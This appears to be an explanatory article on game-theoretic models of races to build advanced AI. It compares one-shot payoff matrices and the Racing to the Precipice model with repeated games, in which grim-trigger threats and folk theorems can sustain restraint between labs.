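# AI race models: one-shot games compared with repeated play and learning

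## What a game over time adds to a one-shot race

In an AI race, companies or countries compete to be first to build more capable artificial intelligence, and going faster usually means taking less care over safety. Researchers study such races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the possible outcomes by each player's preferences.

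The simplest useful model of a race has two developers, each with two options. A developer can go carefully, testing a system before building a stronger one, or go fast. If both choose once, without seeing the other's choice, the game is one-shot, or static. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts static games with dynamic ones, in which players act in a definite order over time. Many analyses of AI competition start with a static game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) opens with a one-shot game between the United States and China and adds repetition later. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that decide once whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all economically relevant work.

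Theorists predict what players will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by switching alone. If either of two fast-moving companies would lose by slowing down alone, then both going fast is a Nash equilibrium, even if both would prefer to go slowly together.

### Three payoff patterns

The players' incentives in the two-by-two race depend on how they rank four outcomes. By convention, R (reward) is the payoff when both are careful, and P (punishment) is the payoff when both are fast. When only one is fast, that player gets T (temptation) and the careful one gets S (the sucker's payoff). The table gives one set of payoffs for each of three patterns, and each set applies to both players.

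| Pattern | Both careful (R) | Fast against a careful rival (T) | Careful against a fast rival (S) | Both fast (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Deadlock | 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma figures come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to present a view it rejects, that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its competitors do. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. If its rival is careful, a country gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by being careful. If its rival hurries, it gets 2 by hurrying and 0 by being careful. Hurrying is therefore a dominant strategy, since it is better whatever the rival does. Both countries hurrying is the only Nash equilibrium, and each gets 2, although each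 would get 3 if both were careful.

In the stag hunt, care is the best reply to care. The name comes from a story in Rousseau about two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the numbers in the table. If the rival is careful, a player gets 4 from care and 3 from speed. If the rival goes fast, the player gets 0 from care and still gets 3 from speed. Mutual care and mutual speed are therefore both equilibria, and both players prefer mutual care. But because speed guarantees 3, care is the better choice only for a player who is more than 75% sure that the rival will be careful. Two developers who would both like to slow down may still race because neither is sure enough that the other will slow down.

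In a deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by choosing speed whatever the other does, but both also prefer mutual speed to mutual care. A single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock, since each player gets 2 if both choose speed and 1 if both choose care. A treaty to slow down would make both worse off, so neither would want one.

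Writers disagree about which pattern fits AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the pattern from three quantities: W, the gain from winning with an AI that stays under control; D, the loss if the winner's AI escapes control; and q, the probability that it escapes. If neither side builds, both get zero. A side that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, this threshold is 10%, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma below it and a stag hunt above it. At very low values of q, the race becomes a deadlock, provided that the harm from losing it is smaller than the gain from winning.

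Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race to AGI could dominate the losers. At one step in their argument, having already lowered P to 1, they cut T from 4 to 3, which makes it equal to R, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies a game with T equal to R as a weak prisoner's dilemma. Mutual care is now an equilibrium, but a player still never does worse by going fast than by being careful, and does better by going fast whenever the rival is fast. Different decisions by a developer may also fit different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on game theory, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

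### What a single choice leaves out

All these matrices treat the danger as a known number and the choice as final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this problem using the example of a lake polluted by fertilizer. A woman who owns property on the shore decides each month how much fertilizer to use on her garden, rather than deciding once whether to use any. She makes each decision after seeing what her neighbours did and how the lake changed.

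Her neighbours' conduct corresponds to the rival's moves. In a one-shot race, neither player can respond to the other's choice. Letting the players take turns does not by itself change the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma above. Suppose one country moves first, in full view of the other. If it is careful, the other gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If it goes fast, the other gets 2 by going fast and 0 by being careful. The second country therefore goes fast either way, and the first, foreseeing this, goes fast too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* makes the general point that this game has the same outcome whether the players move together or in sequence. In the stag hunt, taking turns is enough. If the first country is visibly careful, the other gets 4 by being careful and 3 by going fast, so both end up careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, a reply can hold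 a player back only if the game continues after it, so that a player who takes the 4 now can still lose something later.

The condition of the lake corresponds to evidence about the danger. Developers learn how dangerous a technology is partly by building it, through tests that go wrong and accidents that stop short of catastrophe. A static model has no point at which they could learn this. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence as an objective quantity set outside the game, and leave the players' possibly differing beliefs about it to future work.

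A one-shot game also leaves out reputation, because the players have no past behavior to judge each other by. In a game over time, rivals have some reason to believe a company's next promise if it once held back a profitable model after a failed safety test, and reason to doubt it if the company promised to hold back such a model but released it anyway.

Developers also release one system after another, each with its own revenue and risk. The race modelled by Roussel and colleagues ends once one state has superintelligence, though they grant that the loser might still build its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that catastrophe could come at several stages, including long after the first AGI. Adding up the rounds can also change the pattern of the game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, each round is a deadlock, but unsafe play builds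 up a private risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each, while two who always play unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping the loss. Once that risk passes about 13%, both players would do better if both played safe, even though unsafe play still earns more points in every round.

Finally, rivals can bargain again. Two companies that are level today may agree to slow down together, and a year later one of them may be far ahead and want different terms. A one-shot model allows at most one agreement, which no one can later break or renew. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, first model two countries that choose once, at the outset, between a baseline and an accelerated pace. They then acknowledge that countries and firms in practice keep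 revising their strategies as information and priorities change, and build a second version with many rounds.

### Patience, risk and credible threats

In a game over time, the discount factor is the weight a player puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's, adjusted for the chance that there is a next period. A company that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, and sees a 5% chance that the race will be over by then, has a discount factor of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Both reasons for giving later payoffs less weight came up in early work on the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash's comments on their draft distinguished games with a known last round from games that go on indefinitely.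 He observed that an indefinite game can be treated either as having a fixed chance of ending after each round or as discounting later payoffs at a fixed rate.

The hazard is the rate at which a disaster arrives, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard λ, the chance of getting through t years without a disaster is exp(−λt). If the most advanced systems carry a hazard of 2% a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 18%. For a company whose profits would end with the disaster, the hazard works like extra impatience, because it makes future profits less likely to arrive. Unlike ordinary impatience, which is fixed, the hazard may depend on how fast the players choose to go. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the hazard is zero as long as the most capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle, and positive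 above it.

Models of races over time also differ in what the players can react to. An open-loop strategy is a schedule of actions fixed at the start and followed whatever the rival does. For example, a company follows an open-loop strategy if it commits to a stronger model every six months for three years and would keep to that plan even if its only competitor shut down. Fudenberg and Koh trace how economic models of research races changed over time. In models from around 1980, each firm makes a single investment choice. In Reinganum's 1982 work, firms follow open-loop schedules, and in models from 1983 onwards, they watch each other's progress and respond.

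When players can respond to each other, they can also make threats, which may or may not be credible. Suppose company A warns company B that it will release an untested system if B does. If B stays careful, each earns 3. If B rushes and A carries out the threat, each earns 0. If B rushes and A holds back, B earns 4 and A earns 1. A making the threat and B staying careful is a Nash equilibrium, because B would drop from 3 to 0 by rushing, and A never has to act on the threat. But if B did rush, A would hold back, since it would earn 1 instead of 0. B can work this out in advance, so it rushes.

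A's threat is not credible, meaning that A would not carry it out if B released its untested system (Heller 2026, *Extensive-form games and subgame-perfect equilibrium*). A Nash equilibrium can still include such a threat because it does not require best replies in situations that the players' strategies never bring about. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the strategies to remain best replies after every possible history, including those that nobody expects. A's warning can be part of one only if A would prefer to release its own system once B's untested system is on sale. If retaliating earned A 2 instead of 0, perhaps by winning back customers, the warning would be credible and B would stay careful. A threat to race therefore deters only if the player making it would want to race after its rival has done so, and a promise of restraint has to meet the same condition.

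A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players respond only to the current position in the race, not to how it arose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the position consists of both firms' capabilities and the state of safety. A firm plays this way if, for example, it slows down whenever its systems get too far ahead of safety research, regardless of who broke a promise last year. The restriction makes a model much easier to solve because players need no memory, but it prevents them from punishing a rival just for having cheated. A firm can still respond to a lead that its rival gained by cheating, because the lead is part of the position. Once the firm has caught up, it must treat that rival as it would one that had always kept its word.

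Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, argue for moving beyond static models of races between states. They note that many models of arms and technology races, including "Racing to the Precipice" by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, are static and have a known endpoint. They argue that researchers cannot use such models to study whether the threat of mutual defection can enforce restraint, or how players' incentives will change during the race. Infinitely repeated games allow both questions, but the usual versions leave out the stocks of weapons or knowledge that carry over from one period to the next. They also object to considering only Markov perfect equilibria, arguing that players then cannot secure cooperation by threatening to punish whoever breaks it. That objection applies fully when cheating doesn't show in the players' current positions, but it is weaker when cheating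 gives a player a visible lead.

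## Racing to the Precipice: the one-shot model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first true AI, on the assumption that such an AI will be extremely powerful. The teams could be companies or countries. Each has a capability c, which measures how well its skill and resources equip it to build AI. Capability is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s once, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

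The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams don't add to the risk. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

μ determines how much a team can gain by reducing its safety precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, most gaps in capability are larger than 1. If μ is 0.1, any team can overtake any other by giving up slightly more than a tenth of its safety.

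### The equilibrium when capabilities are public

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 and that enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.1. The laggard can beat that with a safety level just under 0.5, which gives it a payoff just under 0.5. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it competes. If the leader instead chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.3, and the laggard needs a safety level below 0.3 to win. Its payoff from winning would then be slightly less than 0.3, while letting the leader win gives it 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to compete.

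In general, a laggard that trails by Δ can win with a safety level just under s − Δ, or concede and get (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the leader's equilibrium safety level, capped at 1. In the example it is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. With a lead of 0.1, the chance would be 80%, and with a lead of 0.5 or more, zero.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also give the laggard's choice, which is (1 − e)Δ/e, or 0.3 in the example. Both scores are then 0.3, and the leader wins the tie. If the leader took any more care, it would lose. Under this tie rule there are other equilibria, including a worse one in which the laggard takes no precautions and the leader chooses 0.3. But Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that there is only one equilibrium once luck affects the race, and that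 it approaches 0.6 for the leader and 0.3 for the laggard as the effect of luck shrinks.

The leader gives up safety in advance because it has only one move. Suppose both teams start at full safety and can respond to each other's cuts before either finishes. The laggard's expected payoff is 0.5 if it stays there. If it cuts its safety, the leader can cut too, and once the leader is at 0.6 and the laggard at 0.3, the laggard's expected payoff is only 0.3. A laggard that foresaw this would not make the first cut, provided the leader would notice it in time.

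Armstrong and colleagues have a gloomier picture of a race that takes time. They describe a ratchet in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others, until no team gains by cutting further. The teams respond to the last cut without considering how the others will react to their own. "Racing to the Precipice" mentions in a footnote that a dynamic process could replace the jump straight to equilibrium, but treats the simple model as enough for useful insights. When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) republished the paper in *AI & Society*, they made their practical advice conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models.

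### Number of teams, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. In 2013, they thought AI researchers were close to the second case, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build.

If capabilities are unknown, all n teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1. If each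 team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Capabilities unknown | Each team knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

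Adding teams usually raises the risk. When capabilities are unknown, each team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one, so it gives less weight to the danger of its own AI. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team seldom beats four others. These results depend on each team treating its rivals' precautions as fixed. If a team's cuts could lead four rivals to make cuts too, it would have another reason to hold back, but that reason is absent when each team moves only once.

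Lower enmity reduces the risk, since a team that minds losing less will give up less safety to win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. They also suggest that teams could agree to leave the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous. But in a one-shot race, a team that broke the agreement would face no later consequence, so an outsider would have to enforce it. The model also fixes enmity at the start, whereas in a long race it could change with how the teams treat each other.

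Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Compared with each team knowing only its own capability, making all capabilities public raises the risk in the first row of the table and lowers it in the last. When teams know only their own capability, the danger is that a weak team wins, which can happen only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from a close second. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls faster than the chance of a close second, so public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge.

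In this model, a team can use information only to judge how much safety it must give up. If teams could move more than once, the same information could reassure a team that a rival was keeping its precautions in place. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, questions the model's assumption that each lab chooses a level of precautions and keeps to it until it builds AGI. The commenter suggests that a real lab might invest far more in safety if its leaders came to believe that their current work was dangerous, in which case knowing more about its own capability would make the race safer.

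### Adding luck

In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states developing a dangerous military technology, and make the outcome partly random. A state with score k₁ beats a rival with score k₂ with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)). The parameter m, which they call the decisiveness of the race, measures how reliably a lead wins, not the size of the prize. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 62% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

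Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because cutting safety then does more to raise a state's chance of winning. When capabilities are public, states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer when it is below. As luck becomes more important, closely matched states that know each other's capability take much more care, because cutting safety no longer improves their chances much. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. The warning against openness in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore holds only when decisiveness is high enough.

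Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since the loser may run dangerous tests too. The more overall safety depends on the loser's precautions, the riskier the race becomes. Each state's precautions still slow it down, but it now gets only part of the benefit. The loser also tends to be the weaker state, which has usually taken fewer precautions.

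Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race with private capabilities, in which a state that thinks it is weak takes risks. Their example of a close race with public capabilities is the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to the delayed American satellite project, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik.

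In both cases one side was responding to something the other had said or done. The model can represent what a state believes when it chooses, but not a boast or launch that changes that belief, or the rival's decision to boast or launch. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying to future work. They add that information may have different effects where agreements are possible, because each state can then make its conduct depend on what it sees the other doing.

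Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it greatly increased its spending. A one-shot model can compare an uncertain race with a predictable one, but it can't show how a state behaves in the uncertain phase if it expects a predictable phase to follow.

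### How many firms there are

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how market structure affects a race between companies. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

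In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Firms race even when the market is larger and achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

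As an illustration, suppose that a working AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, that a catastrophe means a loss of 9 for every firm, and that any firm's AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. Building AGI first then has an expected value of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 for a firm. If a rival builds it first, the firm's expected value is −1.8. The firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, which would leave it at 0, but if somebody is going to build it, the firm would rather be first.

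Market size also matters for policies that limit computing power. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that its effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can do safety work while still racing, so limiting computing power there could increase the risk.

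Firms race for a prize of negative value only if each takes the others' racing as given. Because they all choose once, at the same time, no firm can offer to stop for as long as the others do. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm could convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors would slow down too, and all of them could end up better off. In a one-shot game, only something outside the game, such as a law or a binding contract, can make that commitment credible. Over many rounds, a firm might build that credibility through its conduct.

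Adding time does not always remove the result, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race in continuous time, treating AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or postpone. It still finds a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. Because the modeled race is close to winner-takes-all, firms have little to gain by waiting.

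### The case for static models

A one-shot model is useful partly because it isolates a single incentive. In the public race of *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety depends only on its lead and on enmity, so the effect of changing either is easy to see. In a model with many rounds, a change in enmity would also alter which threats are credible and what a good reputation is worth. The simplicity of *Racing to the Precipice* also makes its model easy to reuse. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adopts its variables for capability, safety level and enmity to study a promise by AI firms to share extraordinary profits, which would narrow the gap between winning and losing.

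A result from a one-shot game can also hold in a model with many rounds. In the one-shot game by Abraham and colleagues, suppose that a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of reaching AGI first from 50% to 70%, and that coming first rather than second is worth 10. Accelerating then gains it 2. If the shared loss from a riskier AGI is below 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is above 2, mutual restraint is an equilibrium. In their simplest version with many rounds, where each country keeps to one pace until AGI arrives, the same comparison still helps determine whether restraint is stable, but so do the returns from AI developed along the way.

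A static baseline also lets researchers see the effect of each feature they add. Root starts from a one-shot game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, then adds destabilizing weapons, repetition and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition worse, even repetition, which one might expect to help. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control.

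Some races are close to one-shot games even though they last for years. If two countries work in secret and each learns what the other did only when one succeeds, neither can reward the other for restraint or punish it for speed during the race. The American atomic bomb project was close to this. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take up the work, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

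Even when rivals keep secrets from each other, a team can still learn about its own technology. During the same project, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay so that the scientists could do more calculations and tests. They did the calculations and concluded that ignition was very unlikely, although some kept worrying until after the first test.

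## Repeated play: when the threat of future racing sustains restraint

AI companies see far more of each other's work than wartime bomb projects did, and they compete again with every new model. Suppose two labs each choose between testing a new model fully and rushing it out. For that release, each earns 3 if both test and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round both labs would rush. But if they expect to keep facing this choice with each new release, a lab that rushes now risks a race in every later round.

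### How patient the labs must be

The simplest strategy that uses this risk is the grim trigger. Each lab tests fully until it sees the other rush, and from then on it rushes every release. With a discount factor of δ, a lab that keeps testing gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A lab that rushes gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). At a discount factor of 0.9, testing is worth 30 and rushing 14. At 0.3, testing is worth about 4.3 and rushing about 5.4, so the threat does not deter rushing.

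In general, restraint holds if R/(1 − δ) is at least T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

T − R is what a lab gains in the round it defects, and T − P is how far its payoff falls once the other lab responds. Here the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people who play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI partner, uses the same formula. Its payoffs give a threshold of 0.35, well below the 0.8 chance that each game continues for another round.

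The threat is credible because, once a lab has rushed, each lab expects the other to keep rushing, and the best reply to rushing is to rush. The grim trigger is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided the labs don't know which release will be the last.

Restraint sustained by the threat of future racing is one case of a more general result, the folk theorem. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than a one-shot equilibrium does, by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that with harsher threats, two patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other can force on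 it when it responds as well as it can.

Neither lab can punish the other more harshly than by rushing, because a lab can always get at least 1 by rushing, which is also its payoff when both rush. In other games, players can push a defector's payoff below the one-shot equilibrium, for example by selling at a loss for a while. This also hurts the punisher, who might prefer not to do it. In Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, the punishment therefore lasts only a set number of rounds, and a player who fails to carry it out is punished in turn.

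### Late detection and an uncertain end

The threshold of 0.5 applies when each lab learns of a defection before the next release. If the other lab finds out only after k releases, the defector earns 5 in each of those k rounds before its payoff drops to 1. The condition then becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. When k is 4, the discount factor must be at least 0.84.

If the game ends after each round with constant probability h, and β measures patience alone, the discount factor is δ = β(1 − h). The table shows the lowest β at which the grim trigger still sustains restraint between the two labs.

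| Chance that the game ends after each round | Defection seen after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.88 | impossible |

With a β of 0.9, the threat of future racing could keep a lab restrained despite either a 20% chance that the game ends or a four-round lag, but not despite both.

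Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derive the same two corrections for firms that keep prices high without an agreement. In their model, a firm that undercuts the others gains until they can change their own prices, so the calendar time before they respond matters more than the number of sales. If labs release models twice as often but still take as many months to notice a skipped test, restraint is no easier to sustain. Ivaldi and colleagues also report that the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers. Larger and rarer contracts gave each supplier more to gain by undercutting and delayed any retaliation. A lab changes the incentives in the same way when it saves up several generations of improvements for a single release.

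The factor 1 − h is accurate only if defecting changes neither the chance that the competition ends nor how good or bad that end is for the lab. In one case that Ivaldi and colleagues analyze, a drastic innovation drives one of two firms out of the market, and each firm is equally likely to make it, whatever prices they charge. But a lab that rushes may raise its own chance of a breakthrough that ends the competition. Its gain from defecting is then larger than T − R, and it must be more patient than the table indicates.

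### More labs, and unequal ones

If n firms share a market equally and one of them can take all the customers for a round by undercutting the others, the threshold is 1 − 1/n. It rises from 0.5 with two firms to 0.67 with three and 0.8 with five, because each firm has a smaller share to protect and more customers to take. How far this applies to AI depends on how much business a lab would win by rushing out a model. If a defecting lab would earn 5 however many rivals it had, the threshold would stay at 0.5. Newcomers weaken the threat in any case, because a lab has little to lose from a future race if they will take its profits anyway.

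The grim trigger also cannot single out a defector among several labs. When one of five labs defects, the four that kept testing end up in the race too. In Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for three or more players, the group can reward those who carry out a punishment. This works only if the players' payoffs can be varied separately, a condition Fudenberg and Maskin call full dimensionality.

Ivaldi and colleagues find that differences between firms make collusion harder, since a price war hurts a low-cost firm less. Suppose one of the two labs is ahead and would get 2.5 in a permanent race instead of 1. Its threshold is then (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5), or 0.8, while its rival's is still 0.5. Unequal terms would make restraint easier to sustain. If restraint gave the leader 3.5 and its rival 2.5, the thresholds would be 0.6 and 0.625. Ivaldi and colleagues likewise conclude that collusion between unequal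 firms works best when the low-cost firm gets the larger market share. Labs at different levels may therefore do better with a rule that lets the leader keep part of its lead than with one that requires it to wait until the other has caught up.

### Punishing the innocent

Labs can also misread each other. A competitor's model may come out early because the competitor skipped tests, or because it found a faster way to train. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study a similar problem among firms that secretly choose how much to produce. Each firm sees only the market price, which falls when a rival overproduces but also when demand happens to be weak. The firms hold back production until the price drops below a trigger level. They then compete normally for a fixed number of periods before holding back again.

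No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so every firm knows that a low price comes from weak demand. They all punish it anyway, because if they didn't, each could overproduce and blame the market. Green and Porter conclude that repeated price wars can be part of successful collusion, whereas others had taken them as a sign that collusion kept failing.

Such mistakes do more harm the longer the punishment lasts. Suppose the two labs have a discount factor of 0.9 and always notice a skipped test, but see a false alarm in 10% of the rounds in which both were careful. With the grim trigger, they test for ten rounds on average and then race forever, and their discounted payoff averages about 2.05 per round. If they race for only two rounds after each alarm, the average is 2.7, and the threat still deters cheating. A single round of racing would not be enough to deter it. Even with the two-round rule,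 they race in about a sixth of all rounds, although neither has cheated.

Labs could also reduce the temptation to cheat by agreeing to a less demanding standard of testing, which a lab would gain less by breaking. Similarly, in related work that Green and Porter describe, firms give up some profit in normal times so that they need fewer and shorter price wars.

Green and Porter assume a stable industry in which all firms see the same price. AI labs can all see a release date, but they may disagree about whether it was suspiciously early. If one lab thinks a punishment has begun and the other doesn't, the second will mistake the first lab's rushed release for a new defection.

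### When the rounds are not alike

In a repeated game, every round offers the same actions and payoffs, whatever happened before. But in an AI race, a lab that rushes once may gain customers, data or skilled staff that help it in every later round. If a single defection gave a lab a lasting lead, and it could then expect 3 per round in the race that followed instead of 1, its threshold would be (5 − 3)/(5 − 3), or 1, so the threat of a race could not deter it, however patient it was.

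Theorists study such cases as stochastic games, in which payoffs depend on a state, such as each lab's capability, that the players' actions can change. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, showed that very patient players can have as wide a range of equilibria in these games as in repeated games. Renault and Ziliotto (2014) list the theorem's assumptions in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*. The long-run payoffs that players can reach and their long-run minimax payoffs must not depend on the starting state. The set of reachable payoffs must also have full dimension, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem.

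The starting state stops mattering if no single player can make a change permanent. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, give the example of firms that gain know-how with each sale and lose it through organizational forgetting. An AI race in which the lead keeps changing hands might meet this condition, but a race that one lab can win permanently or end with a catastrophe does not. They also point out that even a one-shot game counts as a stochastic game, with a first round followed by a state that no one can leave. Calling a race a stochastic game is therefore not evidence that threats about the future will work in it.

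The theorem also applies only to players so patient that the time it takes to move from one state to another hardly matters to them, as *Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games with Gradual State Changes* explains. It therefore doesn't apply to a lab that would run out of money after two years in second place.

If these assumptions fail, restraint may still be possible, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capabilities never fall, yet under certain conditions a grim trigger can sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing forever to racing forever.

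### Too many equilibria

The usual objection to the folk theorem is that it allows almost any outcome. At a discount factor of 0.9, it is an equilibrium for both labs to test forever, but it is also an equilibrium for both to rush forever, because neither gains by testing alone. In another equilibrium, lab A always tests and lab B rushes every second release, and any departure starts a permanent race. A averages roughly 1.5 per round and B roughly 4. A accepts this because a permanent race would give it only 1 per round.

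*Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that almost any behavior over a limited period is consistent with some subgame-perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game. Ten years of records from AI labs could therefore hardly contradict the theory. Ivaldi and colleagues also concede that economic theory is of little help in predicting which equilibrium an industry will reach. When the discount factor is above the threshold, the threat of racing can sustain restraint, but restraint isn't necessarily likely.

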